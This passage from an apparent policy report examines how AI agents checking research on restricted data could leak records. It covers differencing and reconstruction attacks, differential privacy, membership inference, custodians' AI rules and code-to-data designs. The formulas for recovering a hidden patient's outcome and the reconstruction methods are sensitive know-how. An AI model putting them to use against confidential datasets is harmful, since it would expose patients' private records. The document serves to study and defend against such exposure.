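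Schwartz and colleagues ran their small-removal test on 1,908 articles. In 963 of them, about half, removing a single unit changed a reported estimate by more than 100%, enough to move an estimate of 2 above 4 or below 0. An article can report hundreds of estimates, and one close to zero can easily double without affecting the conclusion, so this result does not mean that half the articles are wrong. A unit in an economics dataset may be a firm or a region rather than a person.

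If the same test were run on restricted data instead of public packages, its report would contain two estimates from samples that differ by one record, and that record would have been selected because it was unusual.

How much a reader could calculate depends on the analysis. The simplest version of the hospital regression only compares weekend with weekday discharges, so a reader can work out both return rates from its coefficients. Suppose 360 of 3,000 weekend patients returned, a rate of 12.000%. If the checker drops a weekend patient who returned, the rate falls to 11.971%. If the dropped patient did not return, it rises to 12.004%. The weekday rate doesn't change, so the reader learns that the patient went home on a weekend and whether they came back. Rounded to one decimal place, all three weekend rates would be 12.0%. The reader would still have to know who the patient was, but a note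 such as "excluding one patient aged 104" might be enough to identify them.

The calculation takes more information when the regression has other variables. Ritchie (2011), in *Disclosure control for regression outputs*, worked out what an outsider could learn from two regressions that differ by one record. With one explanatory variable *x*, the extra person's outcome is:

*y*₀ = (*N* + 1)*a*₀ − *Na* + *N* *m*(*b*₀ − *b*) + *b*₀*x*₀

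Here *N* is the size of the smaller sample and *m* is the mean of *x* in it. The intercept and slope are *a* and *b* without the extra person, and *a*₀ and *b*₀ with that person, whose value of *x* is *x*₀. The formula works because the prediction errors of such a regression always add up to zero, so the coefficients and the mean of *x* give the total of the outcomes in each sample. Subtracting the smaller sample's total from the larger one's gives the extra person's outcome, as in the income example. With more variables, the outsider needs the mean of each one and the extra person's value on each.

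Ritchie concluded that such cases are rare and that regression results are generally safe to release. In *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues (2023) likewise see no risk of differencing from regression coefficients in practice, because adding a person changes every coefficient. They make an exception for regressions with only one or two yes-or-no variables, which amount to tables of means.

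This reassurance may not apply to the small-removal test. Ritchie assumed that nobody would create a pair of regressions solely to uncover a hidden value, but the test creates similar pairs for a legitimate reason. Medical papers also often print the mean of every variable in their first table, so an outsider who knew the dropped patient's age and diagnosis might have everything the formula requires. Checking software may also miss the risk. Preen, Albashir and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs*, acknowledge that their tool does not yet compare one output with another.

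Rounding is often the last protection for a patient's record. With 12,000 patients, rounding the intercepts to three decimal places could put the calculated outcome off by as much as 12, which hides whether the true value is 0 or 1. But an agent's run log may hold the same coefficients to a dozen or more digits, so a custodian could safely release the printed table and still expose the patient by releasing the log. Ritchie's remedy, which the UK's Office for National Statistics adopted in 2004, is to leave at least one coefficient out of the published results, but a log that records every regression in full would undo that too.

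### Reconstructing a whole dataset

In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that someone with enough summary results can recover most of a dataset, even if every result contains some error. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, explain the proof with a dataset of *n* people, each of whom has one secret that is either yes or no. The attacker knows everything else in the data and asks counting questions, such as how many patients over 60 from a certain postcode have the secret. Each answer is within *E* of the truth. Dinur and Nissim proved two results:

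- If the attacker asks about all 2ⁿ possible groups, they can recover all but at most 4*E* of the secrets.
- If the attacker asks about a number of random groups proportional to *n*, they can very probably recover all but O(*E*²) of the secrets, meaning at most a constant times *E*².

The attacker gets the first result by picking any set of guesses whose counts are within *E* of every answer. Suppose the guesses are wrongly "no" for more than 2*E* people. One of the questions was about exactly that group. Its true count is more than 2*E* and its guessed count is zero, so both counts cannot be within *E* of the answer. The guesses therefore contain at most 2*E* false noes and, by the same argument, at most 2*E* false yeses. With *n* = 100 and answers within 5 of the truth, the attacker gets at least 80 secrets right.

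Nobody could ask 2¹⁰⁰ questions, so the second result matters more in practice. It recovers most of the secrets only if *E* is well below √*n*, which is about 110 for the hospital's 12,000 patients. Exact counts easily meet that condition. *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012) states the theorem for about *n* log *n* questions, a slightly stricter condition.

Cohen and Nissim (*Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, 2018) tried the attack on Diffix, a commercial product that answered unlimited questions about a confidential database and added random noise to each count. They asked 3,500 questions about 73 bank loans and recovered the status of every loan, even though the noise had a standard deviation of 4. The attack also worked perfectly on groups of 110, 130 and 142 loans. In simulations with 100 records and the same noise, accuracy passed 95% at 1,150 questions and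 99% at 2,050. Diffix's maker had invited researchers to attack the product and has since changed it to block this method.

An agent comes closer to these conditions than a person because it can release far more results. A researcher who publishes ten regressions with 20 coefficients each has released 200 numbers, too few to determine 12,000 unknown outcomes. An agent that runs thousands of specifications could release tens of thousands. Suppose the hospital researchers published every column except the one showing whether each patient returned. Each coefficient in an ordinary linear regression is a weighted sum of the hidden outcomes, and a reader can calculate the weights from the published columns. In principle, 600 such regressions with 20 coefficients each would give 12,000 equations, enough to solve for every patient's outcome.

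However, running more regressions does not always reveal more about the hidden outcomes. If the regressions all use the same 12,000 patients and draw on the same 20 variables, their coefficients give at most 20 independent equations, because every coefficient depends on the hidden outcomes only through the same 20 sums. New variables or different groups of patients, such as separate age bands, wards or months, can add further equations. An agent that tests 5,000 combinations of control variables could therefore reveal less than one that runs a single model on 600 subgroups.

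Real subgroups are also far from random. Cohen and Nissim chose their subgroups using the digits of powers of each client's number, which no medical researcher would do. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues point out that breakdowns of one variable do not support this kind of attack, although counts for combinations of several attributes can. Few outsiders would know every other column of the hospital file, and rounding adds error. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, adds that many datasets can fit the same published results, so an attacker may be unable to tell which is real.

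Only results that leave the secure machine help an attacker, so an agent can run any number of regressions internally if the custodian releases only a few. None of these attacks used the output of a replication, which makes full reconstruction a more remote danger than differencing. But preventing reconstruction does not guarantee privacy. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues observe that computing every result from a random half of the records would stop an attacker from recovering the whole dataset but could still expose everyone in that half.

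### Differential privacy

Custodians need a way to separate what a study reveals about people in general from what it reveals about one participant. If a study finds that weekend patients return more often, it reveals something about every weekend patient, including those who were never in the data. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) proposes a leave-one-out comparison, which repeats the analysis without a person's record and checks whether it still predicts that person's data about as well. If it does, the prediction is a general scientific inference, but if the prediction gets much worse, the original result depended on that person's record.

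Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on that dependence. Yang and Reiter call two datasets neighbours if they have the same number of rows and differ in only one. A method *A*, which includes some randomness, satisfies ε-differential privacy if for every pair of neighbours *D* and *D*′ and every possible output *o*:

Pr(*A*(*D*) = *o*) ≤ e^ε × Pr(*A*(*D*′) = *o*)

Epsilon (ε) measures the privacy loss, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, any result is at most about 1.11 times as likely with a patient's real record as with any other record in its place. With ε = 1 the limit is about 2.7 times, and with ε = 10 it is about 22,000 times, which guarantees almost no protection. The US standards agency NIST has published guidelines for evaluating such guarantees, partly because a software vendor may promise that its product makes re-identification impossible.

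The usual method adds random noise from a Laplace distribution. The scale of the noise, which is also its average size, is Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that changing one record could change the result. For the mean of 1,000 values between 0 and 1, Δ is 1/1,000, so a single query at ε = 1 needs noise of scale 0.001. A return rate of 12% would come out between 11.7% and 12.3% about 95% of the time.

Privacy losses from the same records add up. Releasing one result with ε₁ and another with ε₂ gives a total loss of up to ε₁ + ε₂. A custodian who wants to release 100 results with a total of ε = 1 can give each one only ε = 0.01, which raises the scale of the noise to 0.001/0.01 = 0.1.

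| Results released | ε for each | Noise scale | Chance that noise exceeds 5 percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.001 | Practically zero |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 95% |

Results from separate groups of patients do not add up in this way, because each patient's record affects only one of them. Slightly weaker versions of the definition also let the noise grow more slowly, roughly with the square root of the number of results. Differential privacy is still a poor fit for agents that work by trial and error. Kubota and colleagues' system may make 100 attempts at one table, and if the agent could see only noisy results, every attempt would use up part of the privacy budget.

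Variables with a wide range need much more noise. Yang and Reiter point out that analysts must set bounds on each numerical variable, and that incomes might run into the billions. If the upper limit is $1 billion, one record in a sample of 10,000 could change the mean by $100,000, which is more than the average US income of about $70,000. Capping incomes at $500,000 would reduce the possible change to $50 but distort the mean if many people earned more than the cap.

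Fragile results, for which a robustness check matters most, are harder to protect. When removing one record changes an estimate by more than 100%, no differentially private method can reliably report the estimate both with and without that record, because the difference depends entirely on it. If the definition treats datasets with and without one record as neighbours and ε is 1, no method can come close to the correct answer more than 73% of the time in both cases.

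Yang and Reiter therefore suggest that the checker report only whether the new estimate is acceptably close to the published one, not the estimate itself. This yes-or-no answer could still depend on a single record, and noise added directly to it at ε = 1 would have a 60% chance of shifting the 0 or 1 by more than 0.5. So the checker divides the data into separate groups, repeats the analysis in each, counts the groups whose result is close to the published one, and adds noise to the count.

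Each patient belongs to only one group, so one patient can change the count by at most 1. If the hospital's patients were split into 50 groups of 240, the noise at ε = 1 would typically change the count by about 1. But an estimate from 240 patients varies much more than one from 12,000, so the checker may have to accept a wider range of results as close.

### What trained models retain

Reproducing a machine learning paper often means retraining its model. The result is a file of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model fits the data. If a paper describes a model that predicts which hospital patients will return, an agent checking it would train the model on patients' records, probably several times with different settings, and might save the weights from each attempt.

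Some of these files contain records outright. Ritchie and colleagues explain that nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines, two common types of prediction model, store some of their training data as part of the model. Anyone who can open the file may be able to read those rows. A neural network normally stores only weights, but these can still hold traces of particular records, an effect researchers call memorisation.

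Membership inference is an attempt to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Models often make more confident predictions on records they were trained on than on new ones. The attacker runs a person's record through the model and checks whether the prediction is more confident than usual for similar people outside the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a model was trained only on people with Alzheimer's disease, for example, membership reveals the diagnosis.

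An attacker can also use membership inference to fill in a missing fact. Suppose someone knows everything in a patient's record except the diagnosis, which is one of 200 codes. They can test the record with each code and choose the one that the model seems to have been trained on. Domingo-Ferrer points out that guessing a complete record this way is infeasible if it contains 64 or more bits of unknown information. Picking one of 200 codes involves less than 8 bits, so an attacker who already knows most of a record has a much easier task.

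Domingo-Ferrer argues that these attacks work less well in practice than the research literature suggests. Training data seldom cover a whole population, so a match may belong to somebody else. If the data do cover everyone, membership is no secret, and the matching records may have different diagnoses. This argument is good when the attacker knows only a few facts, but much weaker when the attacker has the target's genome or nearly complete record, because nobody else is likely to match.

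He also cites a review of whether any attack on prediction models met four requirements. The model had to have competitive accuracy and not be overfitted (so closely tuned to its training data that it does poorly on new data). The attack had to be reliable and affordable. None of the reviewed attacks met all four requirements. Domingo-Ferrer's own paper is a conceptual analysis with no new experiments, so it does not show how well the latest attacks perform.

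The first two requirements describe a good finished model, and an agent's failed attempts may not meet them. A model too large for the data, or trained for too long, may be overfitted and so leak more than the version in the final report. Researchers are also least likely to check the weights from these failed attempts before sharing a folder.

Domingo-Ferrer acknowledges that researchers have extracted training data from face recognition and language models. He contrasts two studies that disagree on how to prevent this. One found that language models memorised data early in training and that only differential privacy eliminated the problem. The other found that ordinary methods of preventing overfitting gave a better balance of privacy, accuracy and computing requirements.

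The two studies also tested privacy differently. The first planted random sequences in the training data and tried to recover them, whereas the second used standard attack software without planting anything. Random sequences are probably unlike anything else in the data, which makes them easier to detect and may exaggerate the risk to a typical record. But some patients, such as those with rare diseases, also have unusual records. A model might expose them while protecting most of the hospital's patients, so an attack's average success rate would be a poor guide to their risk.

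Training with differential privacy limits what a model can retain about any one person, but Domingo-Ferrer warns that settings strict enough to protect privacy meaningfully can reduce accuracy by ten percentage points or more. If a published model was 85% accurate and a reproduction trained this way reached only 72%, the checker couldn't tell whether the original figure was wrong or the noise added for privacy had caused the difference.

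Data custodians have been cautious about releasing trained models. Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2021), in *Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)*, report interviews with 14 British and six international secure research environments, none of which had a mature process for checking models. Models are harder to check than tables of results because a person can't inspect millions of weights for traces of a patient. The US National Institutes of Health temporarily stopped researchers from sharing generative models based on its restricted human genomic data, or keeping them after a project ended. Its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) sought advice on safer ways to share them.

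A journal that wants to check a model's published accuracy may not need the new weights. The agent could train and test the model inside the secure environment, report the accuracy and delete the weights. The accuracy figure is still a summary of patients' records, but one rounded percentage reveals far less than the model. But nobody could later examine the deleted weights to find out why a reproduction failed, so the custodian might prefer to keep them inside the environment for approved checkers.

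## Whether an AI agent may see restricted data

The fifth premise in the case for added risk is that current rules and technical checks do not prevent enough exposure. Most data use agreements forbid approved users from sharing a dataset with others, so whether an agent may access the data depends largely on whether its language model counts as the researcher's software or as an outsider.

### A tool or a third party

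Suppose the hospital shares its 12,000 records only under a data use agreement, and an approved researcher wants an agent to check the weekend study. She could defend this with three premises:

1. The agreement lets her analyse the records with software, and nobody thinks of a statistics package as receiving data.
2. A language model is also software, and it works on her behalf.
3. Running the model gives the records to no other person or organisation.

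If the model runs on a computer that she controls, all three are plausible. Unlike a statistics package, an agent chooses its own commands. That matters for deciding who is responsible for the commands, but it does not give anyone else the records.

The hospital's lawyer might reply with a different set of premises:

1. The agreement forbids the researcher to give the records to anyone it does not name.
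2. A cloud model runs on a company's computers, so sending it a row gives the company a copy, even if only for a few seconds.
3. The agreement does not name the company.

On this view, she breaks the agreement as soon as the agent sends a row, whether or not anyone at the company reads it. The weak point is the claim that a brief copy amounts to giving the data away. Researchers already keep files with commercial cloud storage companies, and some custodians accept this. The Qualitative Data Repository (QDR) archives interviews and similar material. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Large Language Models (LLMs)* treats an AI company that promises not to keep any data as about as trustworthy as a storage company, at least for the archive's less sensitive data.

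An AI company may review the text it receives for abuse as well as store it. MIMIC is a collection of de-identified hospital records that the repository PhysioNet distributes to approved researchers. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) told researchers using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service to opt out of human review, because their agreement did not allow them to let Microsoft process the records to detect abuse.

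### Three ways to run the model

Both arguments lead to the same conclusion if the model runs on the researcher's own machine with no outside connection, because no company receives anything. QDR calls such models "comparable to other local analysis software" and allows them with any data the researcher may download, although applicants for controlled data must describe their set-up. ICPSR (2024), a US archive of social science data, also lets researchers run isolated models on downloaded restricted files if it approves.

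Isolation constrains an agent more than a statistics package, because an agent needs a connection to search the web and download packages. Smith and colleagues warn that even a local model may be able to reach the internet through less obvious routes. The researcher therefore has to disconnect the whole agent, including its tools.

Both arguments also lead to the same conclusion about consumer chatbots whose providers keep conversations or train on them. ICPSR regards entering data into such a chatbot as redistributing it to the company, and forbids this even for public-use files. The rule also covers datasets that researchers publish themselves through ICPSR under its standard terms. Economists deposit many replication packages there, so an agent could breach the terms of a package that anyone can download, depending on its licence.

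A cloud model is a hard case when its provider has agreed by contract to keep no data. ICPSR does not count giving data to such a model as redistribution, because the provider may not retain a copy. It still bars these models from restricted data, because its security plans require those files to be isolated from the internet. QDR makes the same distinction. Both archives thus accept the researcher's argument that the model is a tool, but they refuse her request because it runs in the cloud.

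PhysioNet is less restrictive. In a 2023 notice, it said that the MIMIC agreement prohibited sending data through APIs, the interfaces that let programs use a company's model, but it also suggested four commercial services. In September 2025, PhysioNet replaced that advice with *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services*. The new notice repeats the prohibition on APIs and requires that outside services keep no data. Anyone who uses a cloud service must verify that it meets this requirement, does not train on the data and allows no human review. The notice recommends no particular service and "strongly" recommends local models.

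PhysioNet's notice bans APIs but also sets conditions for using them, and the two are difficult to reconcile. PhysioNet may mean that a service that keeps nothing is not a third party, but the notice does not say so. PhysioNet also warns that a provider's internal logging or caching can undermine a promise of zero retention, and tells researchers to avoid any service whose practices they cannot fully verify. QDR believes nobody can directly verify companies' claims about how they handle data. If so, a strict reading of the notice would rule out every outside service.

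Researchers have read it less strictly. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) tested 13 language models and sent text derived from MIMIC to outside companies, citing PhysioNet's zero-retention condition. The team published its code but withheld any model output that quoted a report. *Clinical Intent Extraction* (2026) sent MIMIC notes to models only through Amazon's Bedrock service, with zero retention. The researchers also signed a contract under US health privacy law, although de-identified data do not strictly require one. They released their annotations as character positions in the notes, with a script that rebuilds the text for people who already have access to MIMIC.

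### What the rules control

Whether a model is a tool or a third party matters mainly for rules about copies. Custodians also control who uses the data, where they use it, and what happens to any model trained on it.

*Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, a notice issued by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in March 2025, states that researchers violate their agreement if they enter controlled-access genomic data into public AI tools. It also treats a generative model trained on such data as a derivative of the data. Researchers may continue to train these models with NIH's approval, but they may share them only with collaborators who also have approval, and must not keep them after the project closes. They can ask to renew a project that is about to expire, but if it closes, anyone who wanted to check its model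 would have to train it again.

The notice does not mention private contracts under which an AI company keeps no data. But the agreement forbids sharing data with any entity not named in the access request, unless NIH approves in writing. A researcher could presumably ask NIH to approve a particular provider.

NIH already accepts one kind of remote processing. Researchers may upload restricted data to an imputation server, which fills gaps in people's genetic data by comparing them with a reference collection. The server is run for the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute and deletes the data after seven days, and NIH considers this consistent with the ban on transfers. So a remote service can hold records for a week and still count as a tool, provided NIH trusts its security. A commercial AI model might hold them for much less time, but NIH would have far less control over it.

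In May 2025 NIH promised further guidance on sharing and keeping models, but the requirements in the broader policy it proposed that December do not mention generative AI (NIH, 2025). They would require access controls for 11 types of human data, including personal health data and images of the face or head. Researchers could share such data openly only if participants had explicitly agreed and a review found very low risk, or if a law or international agreement allowed it. NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026) contains 142 responses to the proposal. NIH does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026.

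The UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC) keeps data from long-running population studies in a secure research environment. In December 2025 UK LLC let researchers apply to bring AI models in, but not to take them out. By May 2026 it had also banned bringing them in. Researchers may still use AI methods inside the environment, but they may not import a model that has had any training. This rules out language-model agents in practice, because nobody could build a capable one from scratch there.

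The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) forbids its researchers to use restricted data with AI tools "unless explicitly permitted by the data provider", and it makes no exception for local models. An older agreement that does not mention AI therefore rules out AI tools at NBER, whereas QDR would allow an isolated model under its existing terms. NBER bans all AI tools from its "Aging" computing environment because of the data held there and the agreements that cover them.

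| What a rule controls | Example | What it would not stop on its own |
|---|---|---|
| The person | UK LLC admits only accredited researchers named on a project | An agent working through an approved researcher's account |
| The place | ICPSR requires isolation from the internet for restricted downloads | An agent saving extra copies inside the isolated system |
| The copy | PhysioNet forbids outside services to retain records | An agent sending far more rows than the task needs |
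| The derived model | NIH forbids researchers to share generative models trained on its genomic data | Records left in logs or cached files |

Most custodians combine several of these controls. UK LLC, for example, also requires researchers to work from within the UK and to submit every result for review, even a single number that they could memorise. Smith and colleagues note that some agreements or laws require data to stay in the country, so using a cloud model may breach them even if the provider deletes everything.

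### Responsibility for what an agent does

Suppose the approved researcher leaves an agent running overnight on an isolated machine. The agent prints 40 patients' rows while fixing the date format, and its run log records them. In the morning she reads the final table but not the log, then publishes the log with her code so that others can check the work.

She would probably have broken the rules of any of these custodians. QDR holds researchers accountable for all analytic output that AI helps them produce, and PhysioNet makes them responsible for complying with its agreement. NBER requires them to ensure that comments and outputs contain no restricted data. None of these policies specifies whether she had to read the log, or whether she should have kept it, deleted it or given it to the custodian.

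Legal liability is less clear than responsibility under the agreement. The researcher's university may have signed the agreement, and a company may have designed the agent to save everything it printed. Smith and colleagues describe liability for an agent's disclosure as unresolved and rarely addressed by existing agreements and legislation.

The rules for students may be the closest existing model for agents. UK LLC's *Rules for researchers* makes a supervisor responsible for a student's actions and allows UK LLC to suspend both. These rules could easily be extended to agents by treating the researcher as the supervisor. But a student must also hold accreditation and can lose access, which gives the student a personal reason to be careful. The threat of a ban can influence an agent only through the people who build and run it.

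Audits are also designed for a human pace of work. UK LLC's staff examine researchers' scripts and check that their variables match the approved project. A person might write a few dozen scripts, while an agent might write hundreds and delete most of them. Agents may also go beyond the approved question, for example by extending the original analysis. UK LLC would require an amendment or a new application for a new research question. Its May 2026 policy is stricter about AI models, which an approved project can add only after new ethical approval and, ultimately, a new application.

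Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), a research organisation, tells staff in *Getting Started with Claude AI* never to put identifiable information about participants into a prompt "or into a file an AI tool can read". This suits agents better than a rule about prompts alone, which would not cover files that an agent opens by itself. Researchers must therefore consider everything the agent can reach before the run starts. IPA approves Claude only for data that it classes as public or internal, so an agent could not check a study that needs confidential records.

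Custodians can do little to enforce such rules on a researcher's own computer. QDR admits that it is hard to monitor the use of its data in online AI systems and that it relies mainly on good faith and professional norms. It can suspend researchers who break the rules, but only if it learns of the violation.

### Studies that go unchecked

Critics of strict bans argue that such bans leave research on restricted data without independent checks. Such research is common, at least in economics. Vilhuber (2026), the AEA's data editor, reports in *TRACE* that 62% of the 384 papers his team assessed in 2025 used data with access restrictions. The team obtained private access to the data for 45% of these papers, but not for the other 130 or so, about a third of all the papers assessed.

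Outside checkers have even less access to restricted data. Vilhuber points out that the large reproducibility studies published in 2026 had none. One of them obtained data for only 30% of the articles it considered.

Under a ban on AI tools, people could still check these studies, but human checks are slow and expensive, so many studies would remain unchecked. In March 2026, the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), which represents more than 6,000 specialists in health data, asked NIH for clearer rules. AMIA's *Response to RFI NOT-OD-26-023* (2026) calls on NIH to "explicitly enable reproducible and secure AI development" in controlled environments. It also asks whether researchers would meet NIH's requirements by using data enclaves or federated analysis, in which they send code to each institution's data and receive only the results.

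AMIA's request concerned AI development in general and did not ask NIH to admit agents that check published papers. It is still relevant to them, because an agent confined to an enclave needs the same permission as any other AI system there. AMIA also argues that complicated or expensive access procedures disadvantage researchers at poorer institutions. Several respondents to NIH's proposal objected to its security standard on similar grounds. One of them, the neuroscientist Lucina Uddin, wrote that scientists with few resources cannot readily meet the standard and that it effectively prevents data sharing.

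Data holders reply that they would have nothing to share without participants' trust. UK LLC says it imposed its ban because participants and the public may have concerns about security, disclosure and biased results. It wants any use of AI to be acceptable to them. If people withdraw their records, as many did over Care.data, it harms every later study. AMIA agrees that trust is essential. It wants NIH to provide model consent wording that can adapt to new kinds of research, and to tell participants how researchers later use their data.

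The appeal to trust is strongest against sending records to an outside company, which many participants would not have expected. It is weaker against a model that runs inside the secure environment, sends nothing out and checks a finding that participants agreed to support. Some people may object to that too, but UK LLC's policy does not report how many. UK LLC expects to loosen its restriction on bringing models in as the risks become clearer, so the present rule may be a precaution while nobody has measured how often agents leak records.

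Other British groups are looking for something between a ban and free use. Hotchkiss, Squires and Thompson used workshops with researchers, data owners and the public to develop a way to assess the risk of each trained model before release, which they describe in *Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment*. In a guest article for DARE UK, researchers at University College London discuss whether locally run models could help prepare data for analysis.

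### Journals and certification agencies

Journals already have ways to check studies that use confidential data without publishing the data. The American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy*, last revised in February 2026, requires authors who cannot share their data to publish the code, explain how others can apply for access, and preserve the data for at least five years. Authors must also tell the data editor whether they can provide a private copy for checking, but the policy does not mention AI.

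Whether authors may provide that copy depends on their own agreement. The AEA Data Editor suggests, in guidance on private sharing, that authors ask the data provider for permission and promise that the editor will delete the data after the check. Some agreements cover a whole research group, which the editor may be able to join temporarily. An editor who used an ordinary cloud agent might be unable to keep the promise to delete the data, because the AI company may store prompts for weeks.

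Sometimes the editor can't obtain the data. The AEA Data Editor's *NDAs, DUAs in the verification process* (2023) gives the example of SOEP, a long-running survey of German households. Researchers outside Europe receive only 95% of the sample, so an American checker may not be able to reproduce a European author's numbers exactly. Cornell University, where the AEA's editor works, had also been unable to agree to the terms. The editor then looks for a checker in Europe who already has access.

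The AEA's *Policy and Protocol on Third-Party Verifications* defines the verifier as "a person" who has access to the data, took no part in the research and has disclosed any conflicts of interest. An agent could not fill that role, but the protocol does not address whether the person may use one. That presumably depends on the data provider's rules.

France has a more permanent arrangement between the Centre d'accès sécurisé aux données (CASD), a secure environment for confidential French data, and cascad, a non-profit agency that tests whether published results are reproducible. According to CASD's *Reproducibility Certification*, a cascad employee with official accreditation receives a virtual machine containing the authors' code and the confidential data. Access ends with the certification, which should take at most four weeks.

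One specialist agency can save many journals from applying for access separately. Pérignon, a co-founder of the agency cascad, reports in *The Role of Third-Party Verification in Research Reproducibility* that a search found 134 articles based on CASD data in 91 journals. Without cascad, each journal would have needed its own lengthy accreditation. Pérignon also cites an estimate that a single team serving 12 leading economics journals could cut the average cost of a check from $763 to $330.

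He wants certifiers to automate more of their work. He finds that, apart from obtaining access, rebuilding the original computing environment with the right software versions and add-on packages takes the most time. An agent could do much of this without seeing any confidential records. Certification would still cost more than the $55 that Kubota and colleagues spent on model fees. cascad charges €500 for a certification. CASD pays for the secure environment the first time, then charges €2,000 for each further certification on the same project. An agent working there would presumably incur the same €2,000 charge, so replacing the human reviewer could save at most €500 of the €2,500 total.

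Vilhuber proposes a framework called TRACE that would make many repeat runs unnecessary. The data centre that hosts a confidential study would record the original run, including the files before and after each step, their checksums, the software and whether the process was isolated, and then sign the record cryptographically. A journal could confirm that the published tables came from the published code without opening the data. Central banks and the World Bank are already building such systems. But a signed record shows only that the run took place as described. If the hospital's cleaning script had wrongly dropped 300 adults, the signed record would still be valid even though the result was wrong.

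## Letting the agent work without seeing the real data

If the agent never needs a patient's record, it matters less whether an AI company may receive one. An agent checking the hospital study has to write a program that works on the 12,000 admissions, but someone else can run it. Some data holders already offer researchers this arrangement, and it could work for agents too.

### Sending the code to the data

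Suppose the hospital gives the agent the published paper, a codebook and a synthetic file. The codebook gives each column's meaning and permitted values. The synthetic file has the same columns as the real one, but its patients are made up. The agent writes the cleaning script and the regression, and tests them on the synthetic file until they run without errors. It can print any row, search the web and use a cloud model, because none of the rows describes a real patient.

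The agent then submits its program to the hospital. A staff member runs it on the real records, on a machine the agent cannot access, and reviews the output for disclosure risk. The hospital returns only the checked table, which the agent compares with the published one. The agent does not use the coefficients from the synthetic file to judge whether the result replicates.

Smith and colleagues recommend the same separation to researchers who hold confidential data themselves. They expect it to keep working as AI tools and methods of attack change, because the real data never enter the AI process. An agent that uploaded its whole folder by mistake, or followed instructions planted in a package, would expose only artificial patient records.

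How safe that is depends on how the hospital makes the artificial patients. The simplest option is mock data, also called dummy data, which have the right columns but random values. A more realistic method, which Williams, Seeman and Morrison (2026), in *tidysynthesis*, describe, fits a chain of statistical models to the real records. For three columns of the hospital file, the chain would be:

P(age, diagnosis, return) = P(age) × P(diagnosis | age) × P(return | age, diagnosis)

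The program draws an age, then a diagnosis that occurs at that age, then whether a patient of that age with that diagnosis came back. The models need to follow the real records closely enough to keep the patterns that make the file useful, but not so closely that the file could reveal facts about actual patients.

Smith and colleagues also suggest giving the AI a "fingerprint" of the data, which contains no rows but gives the number of columns and each column's type and range. A range can still reveal something about a patient, for example if the oldest is 104, so their software removes extreme values.

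### Services that already work this way

OpenSAFELY lets researchers analyse NHS patients' electronic health records remotely. Its *Data access policy* limits access to approved researchers with approved projects, who must write their code away from the patient data. A researcher specifies the data she needs in a query language, and OpenSAFELY's software can generate a matching dummy dataset on her computer. When her code works, she submits it through a website, and OpenSAFELY runs it in a secure zone within the domain of the organisation that controls the records.

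She can view the results inside that zone and request their release, which output checkers must approve. The Bennett Institute (2025), the Oxford group behind the platform, says that only aggregated results leave the data centre and that many results never leave it. OpenSAFELY also publishes a record of who ran code on patient data and when.

An agent could in principle do the researcher's share of this work, since the dummy data don't describe real people. OpenSAFELY's *Permitted methods policy* forbids studies to run any code that uses large language models. This seems to bar an agent from the secure zone, but not from helping to draft code for an ordinary regression outside it. An approved researcher would still have to submit the code and take responsibility for it.

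The US Census Bureau offers a more realistic stand-in, the SIPP Synthetic Beta. The confidential file behind it links a long-running survey of household income to tax and social security earnings records. The Bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data* explains that applicants describe their project and list the variables they want. The Bureau judges only whether the file contains what the project needs, and generally expects to approve applications within five business days. Researchers develop their programs on the synthetic file, then ask the Bureau to run them on the confidential one. Bailie and Gong report that the returned results go through a disclosure review about as strict as the one for the Bureau's secure research centres.

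The confidential run is necessary because synthetic results are approximate. *A Penny Synthesized Is a Penny Earned?* compared many analyses on the synthetic and confidential data and found a median difference of 8% for descriptive statistics and 24% for regressions. A true coefficient of 0.50 could easily come out as 0.38 or 0.62 on the synthetic file, so an agent that compared this estimate with a published table would wrongly report that the replication had failed.

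Synthetic data may preserve broad conclusions better than exact figures. In *Fully Synthetic Data for the American Community Survey*, Freiman, Totty and Dajani present a prototype that preserved 90% of statistical conclusions, compared with 94% for the survey's existing public sample. They want it to help researchers develop analyses for later validation.

Staff review takes time, which would limit how many programs an agent could submit. A validation server could replace some of that review by automatically adding differentially private noise to each result. *A Feasibility Study of Differentially Private Summary Statistics and Regression Analyses* (Barrientos et al., 2021) tested methods for doing this on US tax records and survey data, but did not open a service to researchers. The noisy results were accurate enough for simple statistics, but accurate regression estimates and confidence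 intervals were hard to produce. An agent could use such a server to find out how many patients went home at a weekend, but might not be able to determine whether those patients returned more often.

The Census Bureau may no longer be able to use such noise. The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026) reports that an order, DAO 216-26, prohibits adding noise to the Bureau's statistics, and that the Bureau's leaders read it as covering formally private methods and most synthetic data. The order still allows synthetic data for testing code and for validation, as long as they are not the final published product. So the SIPP design seems compatible with the order, but a validation server that returned noisy results would not be.

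### Repairing code without reading the errors

Code that works on artificial data often fails on real data. An agent normally fixes the code by reading the error message, which may contain a patient's oddly formatted birth date. Smith and colleagues point out that in fisheries research, a message about a duplicate entry can identify the vessel. Sending these messages back to the agent would undo much of the protection.

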